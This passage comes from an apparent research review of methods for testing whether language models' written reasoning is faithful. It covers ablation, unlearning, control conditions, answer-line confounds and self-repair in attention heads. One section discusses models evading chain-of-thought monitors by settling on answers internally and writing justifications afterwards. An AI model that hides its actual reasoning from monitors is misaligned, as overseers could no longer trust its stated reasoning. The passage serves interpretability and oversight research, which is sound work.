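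Their remedy is to search for the constant that does the least harm. Let *g*(*a*) be the average gap between the intact model's predictions and its predictions when the component is fixed at *a*. Replacing the component with zero gives *g*(0). Replacing it with values from randomly chosen inputs gives the average of *g*(*a*) over those values, which cannot be smaller than the minimum of *g*(*a*). The best constant therefore gives the lowest gap of any replacement that carries no information about the current input. If another such replacement does more harm, the excess must come from spoofing.

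Li and Janson tested GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences in which it had to work out which of two people receives an object. Replacing the median component with the best constant did 11% as much harm as replacing it with zero, 33% as much as using its average and 18% as much as using its value from another input. So about nine-tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation was damage caused by the zero. The model is tiny by current standards and the task is simple, so the percentages may not carry over, but in any model the best constant does no more harm on average than the other replacements.

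The best constant is not the right choice for every experiment. Suppose a component does the same thing in every run, such as pushing the model towards caution. Its average output is then its usual output, so substituting the average changes nothing, and the best constant will show no effect either. Only substituting zero, or a value from a model without that tendency, would show that the behavior depends on the component. This is a serious gap for safety research, because a disposition that is always present is one of the things people most want to find. Spoofing can also be useful when the experimenter wants to send a specific false signal and has predicted the answer it should produce.

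A change in the answer after such a replacement shows that something inside the model affected the answer, but does not by itself show that the written reasoning did, or that the reasoning described what did. To connect the internal change to the written reasoning, researchers have to check how the same replacement affects the text, or compare its effect with and without a chain of thought. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) makes the second comparison. Removing a set of internal features that the model used both when reasoning and when answering directly had similar effects in both cases, so the model seems able to use the same information with or without written reasoning.

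Internal ablation can also test a stated motive, such as the website's instruction in the money-transfer example. If researchers have correctly identified the activity that represents the instruction, suppressing that activity comes much closer to removing the motive than deleting the sentence does.

### Training a step out of the weights

A fact removed from a model's written reasoning may remain in its weights. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, consider this a basic flaw in experiments that edit the text, so they remove the knowledge from the weights instead. They split a chain of thought into sentences and, for each one, train a separate copy of the model to make that sentence less likely. They adjust only the weights where earlier research had located stored facts. The training targets only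 content words, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, because models in early trials lost the ability to write reasoning at all.

They then ask the original model and the altered copy for an answer without any chain of thought, and compute

P(original answer | original model) − P(original answer | altered model)

The test shows whether the model uses the knowledge stated in the text when it answers directly, which bears on the claim that the text describes the process behind the answer. It cannot show whether the text influenced the answer, because neither model writes any reasoning at this point. Tutek and colleagues include only questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, so their test covers only cases in which the model did not need the chain to reach its answer.

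Changing a model's weights could easily do wider damage, and the researchers checked for this. The training lowered the probability of the target sentence by an average of 19% to 72%, depending on the model and question set. It changed at most about 5% of answers to other questions from the same set, and moved scores on a broad knowledge exam by no more than 0.3 percentage points.

Across 16 pairings of model and question set, between 22% and 71% of chains had at least one step whose unlearning changed the answer. Inserting a mistake into the text changed fewer answers in 12 of the 16. Tutek and colleagues conclude that text experiments may underestimate faithfulness, because a model can ignore a written mistake and rely on what it learned in training. However, they count a chain as faithful if unlearning any one of its sentences changes the answer, so longer chains have more chances to qualify.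 Unlearning a sentence that states the answer may also lower that answer's probability without affecting any reasoning. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of a chain's steps whose unlearning changes the answer, which partly corrects for chain length.

Tutek and colleagues allow for three possible explanations when the answer does not change: the training failed to remove the right knowledge, the model had another valid route to the answer, or the stated reasoning was unfaithful. They therefore treat their figure as a lower bound on faithfulness. Facts are easier to unlearn than arithmetic, so the method would be hard to apply to a sum like 204 + 443.

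### How far the methods agree

Sun and colleagues tested whether these methods measure the same thing. They trained small models to do better on one test and checked whether scores on the others rose too. Training on one of Lanham and colleagues' text tests improved a different text test in 45 of 72 combinations on one question set and in 51 of 72 on another. Both results are above the half expected from unrelated tests, but far below what would be expected from four measures of a single property. Training on the unlearning test improved the text tests more often, in 47 of 55 cases.

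Zaman and Srivastava ran the filler and unlearning tests on chains of thought that failed to mention a planted hint. Two Llama models looked more faithful under unlearning, while Google's gemma-3-4b-it looked more faithful under filler. A ranking of models by "faithfulness" can therefore depend on which test the researchers choose. This disagreement is expected because filler tests whether the answer depends on the text, while unlearning tests whether the text matches information the model has stored and uses.

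In the table below, a drop means a fall in the probability of the original outcome, except for paraphrasing, where it means a fall in accuracy.

| Method | Removes | Leaves in place | A drop means | No drop means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop early | All later text | The question and earlier steps | The later text helped to produce the answer | The answer had settled, or the model did not need the rest |
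| Delete a step | One step | All other steps, including any that repeat it | The step's presence mattered | The question or the other steps were enough |
| Insert a mistake | A step's correct content | The question, the earlier steps and a false signal | The model used the altered text in some way | The model ignored the mistake, corrected it or had another route |
| Paraphrase | The exact wording | The meaning, if the paraphrase is good | The wording carried something, or the paraphrase lost some meaning | The answer did not need that wording |
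| Filler | All content | The question and some extra tokens | The content helped, or the filler did harm | The content was unnecessary, perhaps because the model worked silently over the filler |
| Alter a step's numbers, with earlier steps intact and then altered | The step's correct values | The question and the earlier steps, but no later ones | The step had an immediate effect on the answer | The step had no immediate effect, but later steps may need it |
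| Set activity to zero | Everything the component supplies | The other components | The model needs the component, or cannot handle a zero there | The model can manage without it |
| Set activity to its average | Whatever varies between inputs | The component's typical contribution | Information about this input mattered, or the average was misleading | At most the typical contribution matters |
| Use activity from another run | Information about this input | Information about another input | The answer depends on that information, or the false signal did harm | The information was unnecessary, or both runs carried the same |
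| Use the best constant | Whatever varies between inputs | The least harmful fixed value | Information about the input mattered across the task | The task did not need that information |
| Unlearn a step | Knowledge stated in the step | Other knowledge, if the training was precise | The model uses that knowledge to answer directly, or the training did wider damage | The unlearning failed, another route was enough, or the step was unfaithful |

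## Controls to run before reading any result

Suppose a model is adding 204 and 443, and an experimenter changes the 604 in its working to 404, but the model still answers 647. If the model can do this sum without writing anything down, the unchanged answer is no evidence about whether it normally uses its working. Before editing any text, the experimenter should therefore ask the same questions and make the model answer immediately.

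### The question-only control

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, turns this check into a formal condition. Edits to the chain of thought are worth interpreting only if

accuracy with the chain − accuracy with the question alone > ε

where ε is a minimum gap greater than zero, and a statistical test rules out chance as the explanation. Only then does Garcia ask whether corrupting a step lowers accuracy on the same problems.

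On one of Garcia's sets, 100 grade-school word problems, Qwen 2.5-3B (an open model with 3 billion weights) got 97% right when it could read a worked solution and 6% from the question alone, so it easily passed the control. On 60 specially written harder problems, the same model got 18% with the solution and 8% without, a gap that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.18). Phi-3-mini, a model of similar size, passed on the harder problems, getting 80% with the solution and 23% without. Experimenters therefore have to repeat the control for every pairing of model and problem set.

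The result also depends on how researchers make the model answer. Bürger and colleagues start the model's reply with the words "The final answer is:" and measure the probability of each possible answer. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved 53% of a set of nested sums when told to answer immediately, 68% when the problem appeared ten times in the prompt, but only 32% when a meaningless counting sequence followed the problem. The control should establish what the model can do without reasoning, so the highest of these figures is the safest baseline.

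A set of problems can also pass on average even though the model can solve many of them unaided. Qwen 2.5-32B got 96% of 100 problems right with a worked solution and 30% from the question alone. An unchanged answer on those 30 problems is uninformative, so Garcia also analysed the other 70 separately. Bürger and colleagues avoid this by applying their 1% limit to each case.

Failing the control makes only the unchanged answers uninterpretable. If a model can add 204 and 443 immediately but answers 447 after the edit, the text clearly influenced it.

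*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) adds a condition in which the model answers from the chain alone. It separates the question's influence from the chain's by using attention masks, which stop a model from reading chosen parts of its input. If the question alone and the chain alone each lead to 647, the answer is overdetermined.

### Which tasks need written reasoning

In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and others applied the distinction between tasks that do and do not need written reasoning to monitoring. According to Bürger and colleagues, the paper argued that monitoring had failed earlier on tasks where the model did not need written reasoning, and so could have settled on an answer internally and then written a justification. Monitoring worked almost perfectly on tasks where written reasoning was necessary.

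Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, built a test on this distinction. They chose question sets known to be hard for current models, including AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and kept only the questions that a model got right. Another model graded whether each chain of thought contained all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the answer. The five tested models scored between 95% and just over 99%.

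Even benchmarks known to be difficult need a question-only control. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 got 80–90% right on past AIME problems and two other well-known collections without any reasoning. Its success rate was unrelated to how hard the problems were, which suggests that it had memorised many of the answers.

What models can do without writing also varies greatly from one model to the next. Baherwani and colleagues showed 13 recent models ten example questions with bare answers, then made them answer immediately. The tasks were nested sums with five to seven operations and products of two four-digit numbers. Six of the models scored as follows:

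| Model | Nested sums | Four-digit products |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 69.6% |

The figures for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 are less certain because the experimenters could not prefill those models' replies. Even so, the nested sums would be a reasonable test of whether Qwen3-235B relies on its reasoning, while an unchanged answer from GPT-5.5 would mean very little.

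Writing out reasoning still makes a large difference on harder problems. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 80 competition mathematics problems with their reasoning mode on and off. Turning it off cut GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 97.5% to 25%, but Claude Opus 4.8's only from 86.3% to 72.5%. However, a model with its reasoning mode off can still write out steps in its visible reply, so Opus 4.8 might do worse in a true question-only test. Users can't turn off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, so the paper has no comparable figure for it. OpenAI suggests in its safety overview for Astra that the risk of the model evading chain-of-thought monitors may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning.

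A model may need its chain to reach an answer without needing it for the particular thing a monitor is looking for. Bürger and colleagues describe a model that must convert laboratory values into familiar units in writing, but can then take the patient's age into account in a single pass. Age can therefore influence the diagnosis without going through the chain, even though the diagnosis depends on the chain. A stricter test would check whether the model can process the patient's age separately from the chain. The strictest would check whether the task requires the model to spend many consecutive tokens mainly on age. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable only when a task meets this strictest requirement, and they think the tasks in the 2025 paper very likely did.

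The control has to match the claim. Showing that a model cannot choose an action without a chain of thought does not show that a stated motive had to pass through the chain, because the model may have needed the chain for some other part of the task.

### The answer-line confound

A problem set can pass the question-only control and still give misleading results because of where the chain states its answer. Worked solutions in standard mathematics sets usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia divided such solutions into thirds and corrupted the steps in one third at a time, for instance by swapping plus for minus or adding one to a number. The model then read the finished solution and gave its own answer.

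On 300 problems, corrupting the last third of the reasoning cut Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed the final answer line beforehand, the same corruption cut accuracy by only 4 points, from 96% to 92%. So nearly all of the apparent importance of the final steps came from a line that the model could copy.

The separate set of 100 problems shows how easily an experimenter could have missed this. With the answer line in place, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy from 0.970 to 0.210, while corrupting the first or middle third did no harm. The obvious conclusion would have been that the model relies on the final steps of the calculation. (Garcia attaches the same drop of 0.760 to both sets, so the exact ratio between the two formats is less certain than the contrast.)

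The conflicting-answer test checks the explanation more directly. It keeps every step of a correct solution and changes only the final line, so that the working leads to 24 but the last line reads, say, "The answer is 26". On 500 problems, Qwen 2.5-3B gave the planted wrong answer 63% of the time and the right answer 28% of the time. Garcia also combined correct and corrupted working with correct and wrong final lines, using 300 problems for each combination. The model's accuracy was:

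| | Correct final line | Wrong final line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct working | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Corrupted working | 0.95 | 0.02 |

When the final line was correct, the model got nearly every answer right despite bad working. The working still affected its answers, because when the final line was wrong, correct working raised accuracy from 0.02 to 0.40.

The position of the line also matters. In a test on 100 problems, Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when the answer came at the end of the solution, but 2% of the time when it appeared in a header above the question.

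Larger models are much less likely to follow the planted answer. On the same 100 problems, the rate fell from 59% for Qwen 2.5-7B to 6% for the 14B version and 1% for the 32B version. The largest model followed the planted answer on only 1.4% of the 70 problems it could not answer from the question alone, so its resistance did not come from solving the problems unaided. The decline is less steady across other models and formats. Phi-4, which has 14 billion weights, followed the planted answer 30% of the time, and Qwen3-14B did so 48% of the time on a set that stated the wrong answer more forcefully.

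The confound in corruption experiments persists in larger models than the tendency to follow a planted answer does. For Qwen 2.5-14B, corrupting the last third of the solution lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points with the answer line and 2 without it. With no answer line, Qwen 2.5-32B answered all 100 problems correctly, and corrupting any third of the solution lowered its accuracy by at most 2 points. Garcia tested no larger models, so the result may not apply to the strongest current models.

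Experimenters also should not assume that models of this size have stopped copying. GPT-OSS-20B still copied on three-digit sums when the text contained two copies of the total. A model may resist a wrong final line because the rest of the text contradicts it, and still take its answer from the text.

### What the answer-line result undermines

Garcia's result undermines the common inference that the model does its calculating where an edit does the most damage. It also weakens the inference that a step plays no part in producing the answer if corrupting it leaves the answer unchanged. If the correct answer still appears later in the finished chain, the model can copy it, even if the corrupted step was important when the model wrote the chain.

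A model that copies the answer line when it reads a finished chain may still compute through the steps when it writes one. Garcia had Qwen 2.5-3B write its own solutions to 200 problems, interrupted it after each step and asked for the answer. The model was right 1.5% of the time before the first step, 2% after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% when it finished. This is what we would expect if it worked out the answer gradually as it wrote. But when the same model read back its own correct solutions with a wrong final line added, it gave the wrong answer 69% of the time.

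The confound is therefore most serious for experiments that edit one part of a finished chain and keep the rest. Stopping a chain early avoids it if the model has not yet stated its answer. Garcia presents part of the work as a replication of Lanham and colleagues' method, but in Lanham and colleagues' mistake test, the model rewrote the rest of the chain after the edit, so it could not copy the original final line.

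Garcia claims more broadly that corruption experiments locate the answer text, not the computation. Results from the 60 harder problems are partial evidence against this. In those chains, the early steps identified the quantities that later steps used, and no final line repeated the answer. Corrupting the first third cut Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 0.800 to 0.033, while corrupting the last third cut it only to 0.700. The most damaging edits hit the steps that all the others depended on, as expected if the model uses the reasoning.

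Experimenters should record every place where the answer appears in a chain, then run the experiment with and without those statements. Garcia also recommends corrupting the beginning, middle and end separately, because testing only one position cannot distinguish dependence on the answer line from dependence on the reasoning.

### Sham edits, random positions and repeated runs

Researchers who study brain lesions in animals often perform sham operations, which repeat every part of the surgery except the removal of tissue. The equivalent for a chain of thought is a paraphrase, which changes about as much text as the corrupting edit, in the same place, but preserves the meaning. If a paraphrase changes the answer as often as a corrupted step does, the experimenter cannot attribute the effect to the step's content.

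An apparently harmless replacement text can greatly reduce accuracy. In one version of the experiment, Garcia replaced the answer line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Qwen 2.5-7B then put a stray minus sign in front of 94 out of 100 answers, and its accuracy was 6%. Corrupting the last third of the solution raised accuracy to 16%, apparently because it disrupted the misleading sentence. With a blander replacement, accuracy was 27%. In another test on 500 problems, three neutral sentences gave accuracies of 61%, 70% and 75%. An experimenter who tries only one replacement can't tell how much of the effect comes from its wording.

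Making an equally large edit at a random position tests whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane ran this control in Qwen3-4B. The model had to follow a series of made-up facts, writing down the name it reached at each step. The experimenters replaced the activity at one of these names with activity from a run that had reached a different name, and predicted beforehand which final answer should result. The model gave that answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they put the same activity at a random position outside the steps, so most of the effect depended on where they made the edit.

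They also replaced activity after the model had given its answer. As expected, this never changed the answer, but the check is useful because any change would have revealed an error in the code or the scoring. In another control, they inserted the activity for a name from an unrelated problem. The model answered with that name in only 1% to 15% of cases, so it was not usually just repeating the inserted name.

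A positive control shows how large an effect the method can detect. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane replaced the activity at the original fact in the question, the model gave the predicted answer 83% of the time. This makes the 76.9% for written steps look much stronger, since even changing the fact itself did not always work. If an edit to a written step has no effect, and neither does an edit that certainly should, the method is probably at fault.

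Repeated sampling shows how often two unedited runs end in different answers by chance, which the experimenter needs to know before attributing a changed answer to an edit. If a model is right about half the time, the difference in accuracy between ten unedited runs and ten edited ones has a standard error of 22 percentage points. With a thousand runs of each kind, the standard error is about 2 points.

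Bürger and colleagues sampled two independent batches of 1,000 chains for each case and condition. They used one batch to select cases in which removing a fact from the prompt had an effect of more than 8 percentage points, and the other to measure the effect. Using the same chains for both would have biased the results, because some cases pass the threshold partly by luck. They also required an effect to appear in more than five cases of the same kind, so that a quirk in one prompt's wording would not count. This much sampling limited them to models with at most 31 billion weights.

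Garcia avoided random variation by having the models always choose the most probable token. This makes a comparison repeatable, but it produces only one continuation per problem. If two answers are almost equally probable, a tiny shift in probability can change which one the model gives and look like a large effect.

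## When removal has no effect: backup and compensation inside the system

Monkeys look around by making saccades, quick jumps of the eyes from one point to another. Two brain regions can trigger a saccade, the frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain. Each has its own connection to the circuits that move the eyes, and stimulating either one with an electrode makes the eyes jump almost at once. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) reports that when surgeons destroy one of these regions, the monkey has trouble making saccades at first but recovers, whereas destroying both causes lasting trouble.

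Someone who destroyed only a monkey's frontal eye field and tested the animal after it had recovered would find nothing wrong, and might wrongly conclude that the region has nothing to do with eye movements. Researchers can make the same mistake with a language model even after a successful positive control, because the control cannot rule out that something else did the removed part's job.

### Timing and joint removal

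The permanent lesions suggested that the brain has two independent routes for saccades, each sufficient without the other, but another experiment contradicted this. Researchers briefly silenced the superior colliculus with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and then stimulated the frontal eye field. If the routes were independent, the eyes should have jumped as usual. In about half of the cases they did not jump at all, and in the rest they landed in unusually variable places. Bell and Bultitude interpret this to mean that either region can take over from the other, but only after the brain has had time to reorganise. The comparison is imperfect because the lidocaine experiment measured saccades produced by an electrode, while the lesion studies measured the animals' own. But the interpretation fits another finding: the deficit after a single lesion is temporary, which would be odd if a complete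 second route had been running all along.

What researchers learn from disabling a brain region depends on how soon they test afterwards. In *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022) make this point about the auditory cortex, which processes sound. Rapid, temporary silencing shows what an area is normally involved in, while a permanent lesion shows only what the brain still cannot do without that area after it has had time to adapt. They add that some reorganisation happens very quickly, so even temporary silencing is an imperfect test. An immediate deficit can also overstate a region's role, because suddenly silencing the region disturbs others that it sends signals to.

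Removing components together can reveal a contribution that removing them one at a time misses. Slonina and colleagues describe an experiment that silenced two neighbouring areas, the primary auditory cortex and the dorsal zone, by cooling them. The full loss of sound localisation that researchers often attribute to the primary area appeared only when both were cooled. Cooling takes effect within minutes, which leaves little time for reorganisation, so both areas were probably contributing beforehand.

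But joint removal can also mislead, because it is a larger injury than a single removal, and the extra harm may have nothing to do with backup. Bell and Bultitude give an example from research that followed the case of HM. Monkeys that lost either the amygdala or the hippocampus, two structures that HM's surgeons had targeted, were only mildly worse at recognising objects, while monkeys that lost both were much worse. This looked like backup, but removing the structures by suction had unavoidably damaged the cortex nearby. Damage to that cortex alone caused a similar memory deficit, while chemical lesions that destroyed both structures and spared the cortex caused none. A sensible control is to remove other pairs of parts of the same size.

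### Three explanations of a null result

Suppose that removing part A leaves the outcome unchanged, and that the ablation really did remove A. There are at least three explanations:

- **A was idle.** Another part, B, produced the outcome.
- **A had a working duplicate.** A and B were both active, and each was enough. This is redundancy.
- **A had a substitute.** A produced the outcome, and B took over only when A was gone. This is compensation, which researchers who study language models usually call self-repair.

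Further removals can help, as the following table shows, but only up to a point.

| | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | B's contribution once A is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A was idle | No change | Outcome lost | Outcome lost | Same as before |
| Working duplicate | No change | No change | Outcome lost | Same as before |
| Substitute | No change | No change | Outcome lost | Rises from nothing |

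Removing both parts is uninformative unless the experimenter also removes B alone, because the outcome would also disappear if B had been producing it by itself. An experimenter who looks only at the final outcome cannot tell a duplicate from a substitute, whatever combination of parts is removed. The experimenter has to measure the outcome before the substitute takes over, as in the lidocaine experiment, or measure what B does before and after the removal.

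A language model with fixed weights has no recovery period in which an experimenter could measure the loss before the model compensates. Later layers respond to the ablation within the same forward pass, so other components can substitute for the missing one before the model produces its next token. But the experimenter can read every component's output with and without the ablation, which nobody can do in a brain.

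Whether a substitute exists may also depend on the task. Slonina and colleagues describe animals that had to tell rising tones from falling ones after losing the use of their auditory cortex. The animals did very badly when both kinds of tone covered the same range of pitches, but only slightly worse than normal when the ranges partly overlapped. In the easier version, an animal could use the first or last pitch and ignore the direction, so a null result there would be weak evidence about how a healthy animal hears direction.

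### Why counterfactual tests miss causes

Aaron Mueller argued in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) that the problem arises partly because interpretability researchers usually define causes counterfactually. A counterfactual test finds no cause when an outcome is overdetermined, as with the two written copies of the total in GPT-OSS-20B's sums. An automated search that removes components one at a time, and keeps only those whose removal changes the outcome, will therefore discard two components if either alone is enough to produce it.

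Mueller also pointed out that counterfactual dependence does not always hold across a chain of causes. In a standard example from philosophy, a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, one component in a model can trigger another that cancels its effect. Removing the first component then leaves the final output unchanged, even though each step in the chain depends on the one before it.

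One partial remedy is to remove both A and B, then put A back. If the outcome returns, A is sufficient for it. This test finds duplicates that removing one part at a time would miss, but it also finds substitutes that do nothing in the ordinary run. A positive result therefore shows that A can produce the outcome, but doesn't show that A produced it in the ordinary run.

### From backup heads to self-repair

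In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues encountered this problem while studying how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to", where the right next word is "Anna". They found that a few attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, copied the right name to the output. When they removed these heads, other heads, most of them in later layers, began to contribute the name instead. They called these backup heads and suspected that they came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

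In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behavior in a model with 7 billion weights from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout could not be the whole explanation. Their 1,209 prompts asked for facts, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared two measures of importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the raw score of the model's most likely next token. The total effect is how much that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt.

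For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer may also break the layers that depend on it. The gap was largest in the middle of the network, where changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They warned that a small effect from an ablation is poor evidence that a component is unimportant, and that the important components may be the ones most likely to show little effect when removed.

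Part of the recovery came from later attention layers contributing more, which looks like substitution. The rest came from blocks in some late layers that lower the score of whatever token the model currently favours. After the ablation, these blocks lowered it less. When the experimenters removed the attention heads of layer 23, out of 32, this weaker suppression accounted for almost all of the response, and other components had not taken over the work of the removed heads.

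Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a simple example of how removing a component can understate its contribution. One component adds *x* to a token's score, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7*x*, so together they add 0.3*x*. Removing the first component also removes the later one's response, so the score falls by only 0.3*x*, even though the first component had been adding *x*.

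They removed single attention heads from several families of models and tested them on ordinary text, up to a million tokens of it. They defined self-repair as

change in the token's score − change in the removed head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score and removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied enormously from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing the head raised the correct token's score.

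Part of this self-repair comes from rescaling. Before computing its final scores, a model divides its activity by a measure of the activity's overall size. Removing a head usually makes that size smaller, so everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda put this share at around 30%, but they treat the figure as a rough indication because the ratio is hard to measure. They also found small sets of neurons that behaved like the subtracting component in the sum, with different neurons responsible on different prompts. They doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

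They speculated that real substitutes might exist because each layer refines the rough guess at the next token that it receives. If one head fails to do a job, the next head capable of it does it instead. In support, they note that some of the backup heads in GPT-2 small themselves copy names in other kinds of text. But nothing seemed to compensate for the loss of several kinds of head.

### Ablation as a dose

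A single ablation cannot show whether a later component switches on when a signal is missing or was responding to that signal all along. It gives only two measurements, one with the signal and one without, and many response curves could pass through two points. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore varied the strength of the signal in steps.

Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with between 7 and 9 billion weights whether short statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in one fact, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". They measured the margin, which is the average raw score for the right answer words minus the average for the wrong ones. In each model, giving one or two particular neurons the values they had on the other statement in the pair cut the margin by 53% to 57%. The researchers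 call these neurons the core.

Let *a* be a core neuron's value on a statement and *a*′ its value on the paired statement. Halfway between them lies *m* = (*a* + *a*′)/2, a value that carries no information about which statement the model is reading. If an experimenter sets the neuron to any value *v*, the dose is

λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / (*a*′ − *a*)

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the signal that distinguishes the statements, and −1 reverses it.

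In the usual ablations, the dose depends on the data, and the experimenter usually doesn't know what it was. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so *m* is 2. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives a dose of 2(2 − 0)/(1 − 3) = −2, which replaces the signal with an exaggerated version of the opposite one. On the false statement, the same change gives a dose of +2, which exaggerates the correct signal. Setting the neuron to its average gives a dose close to 0 over a balanced set of statements, but the dose can be far from 0 for any one pair. Using a value from another run gives a dose near +1 if that run involved a statement of the same kind, and near −1 if it did not.

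### One line, worked through

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much later units, mostly single neurons, contributed to the verdict. They replaced a unit's value with the value it took on the paired statement, at the same strength of dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive contribution means that the unit was helping the right answer, and a negative one means that it was working against it. Between doses of +1 and −1, the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

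E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to that signal. A unit with a positive γ passes the core's signal on, while a unit with a negative γ, which Ahmad and colleagues call a counterweight, opposes the core.

For one neuron in the last layer of Mistral-7B, own is −0.393 and γ is −0.398. The line gives:

- −0.393 − 0.398 = −0.791 with the signal intact (λ = +1)
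- −0.393 with the signal removed (λ = 0)
- −0.393 + 0.398 = +0.005 with the signal reversed (λ = −1).

The measured contributions were −0.77 on true statements and −0.75 on false ones with the signal intact, and +0.02 and +0.05 with it reversed. The researchers fitted the line partly to measurements at these doses, so the doses of +½ and −½, which they measured afterwards, are a better test. At those doses, the line was off by at most about 2% of the neuron's range.

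If an ordinary ablation happened to land at a dose of 0, this neuron's contribution would rise by 0.40. That would look like compensation, but the neuron would still be pushing against the right answer, half as strongly as before. It supports the right answer only once the core's signal is reversed, because opposing the core then means opposing the wrong answer.

Another Mistral neuron seems to have two effects that cancel in the ordinary run, supporting the answer by one route and opposing the core by another. Its own value is +0.095 and its γ is −0.093, so it contributes 0.002 in the ordinary run and 0.095 once the signal is gone. Those two measurements alone would make it look much more like a dormant backup than the previous neuron does. But a backup that switches on when the core fails should stay near zero until much of the signal is lost and then rise, whereas a straight line fits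 this neuron's contribution well.

### Release or rescue

Of the 81 later units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 passed the signal on. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that what looks like self-repair is a standing opposition that the ablation releases. The two accounts can predict exactly the same result from an ablation, as a version of Rushing and Nanda's sum shows:

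| | Removed part | Other part, before and after | Total before | Total after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue by a substitute | 1.0 | 0, then 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Release of an opponent | 1.0 | −0.7, then 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

If another part took over only after the removal, the removed part had supplied the whole outcome, and the small drop hides most of its contribution. If a part that had been counteracting the removed part did so less after the removal, the small drop correctly measures the removed part's net effect, because the counteraction was already part of the model's normal working. In this second case, ablation is less misleading than it seemed for measuring a part's net effect. It still shows little about what the part does, since a strong effect that is mostly cancelled produces the same small drop as a weak effect.

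Several further results support release. The four models responded in the same way before they were trained to follow instructions. Units also tended to have steeper slopes when their input weights aligned more closely with the core's output (rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82), as expected if the slopes come from the trained network rather than the experiment. But this alignment also tracks how much a unit contributes in the ordinary run, so it is not evidence about the slope alone. In the units that Ahmad and colleagues checked, the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda found explained at most 4.5% of the change. That check doesn't carry over to deletions, because giving a neuron a different value need not shrink the model's overall activity.

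They also re-examined the GPT-2 small heads from 2022. Ten of them are in layers that a change to two of the name-copying heads can affect. Seven of the ten followed the line, all with negative slopes, including five that Wang and colleagues had labelled as backups. The steepest slope by far belonged to a head that other researchers already knew to suppress copied names.

The word "release" fits some of these units better than others. The last-layer Mistral neuron measurably opposes the right answer in an unaltered run, so there is opposition to release. The neuron that starts near zero is harder to classify. A substitute whose contribution grew steadily as more of the signal was removed would also follow a straight line, and since the weights never change, its capacity to do so would also exist before the ablation. For a unit like that, the difference between a standing opposition and a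 gradual rescue is partly a matter of description. The result is evidence against a backup in these units that stays off until something breaks.

### How far the dose account reaches

Of the 81 units, 68 responded reliably to the core. This does not show that a straight line fit their responses better than every other smooth curve, and a slightly curved line predicted the half doses better. Six of the other 13 units narrowly missed the statistical threshold. Counterweights may also predominate partly because Ahmad and colleagues chose units by whether they raised or lowered the scores of words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake".

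The line holds only for doses between +1 and −1. At a dose of −7, the line predicts a contribution of about 2.4 for the last-layer Mistral neuron, but the measured values were 1.4 and 1.7. Ordinary ablations can produce doses outside that range. Setting one of GPT-2 small's name-copying heads to its average produced such a dose for 40% of sentence pairs.

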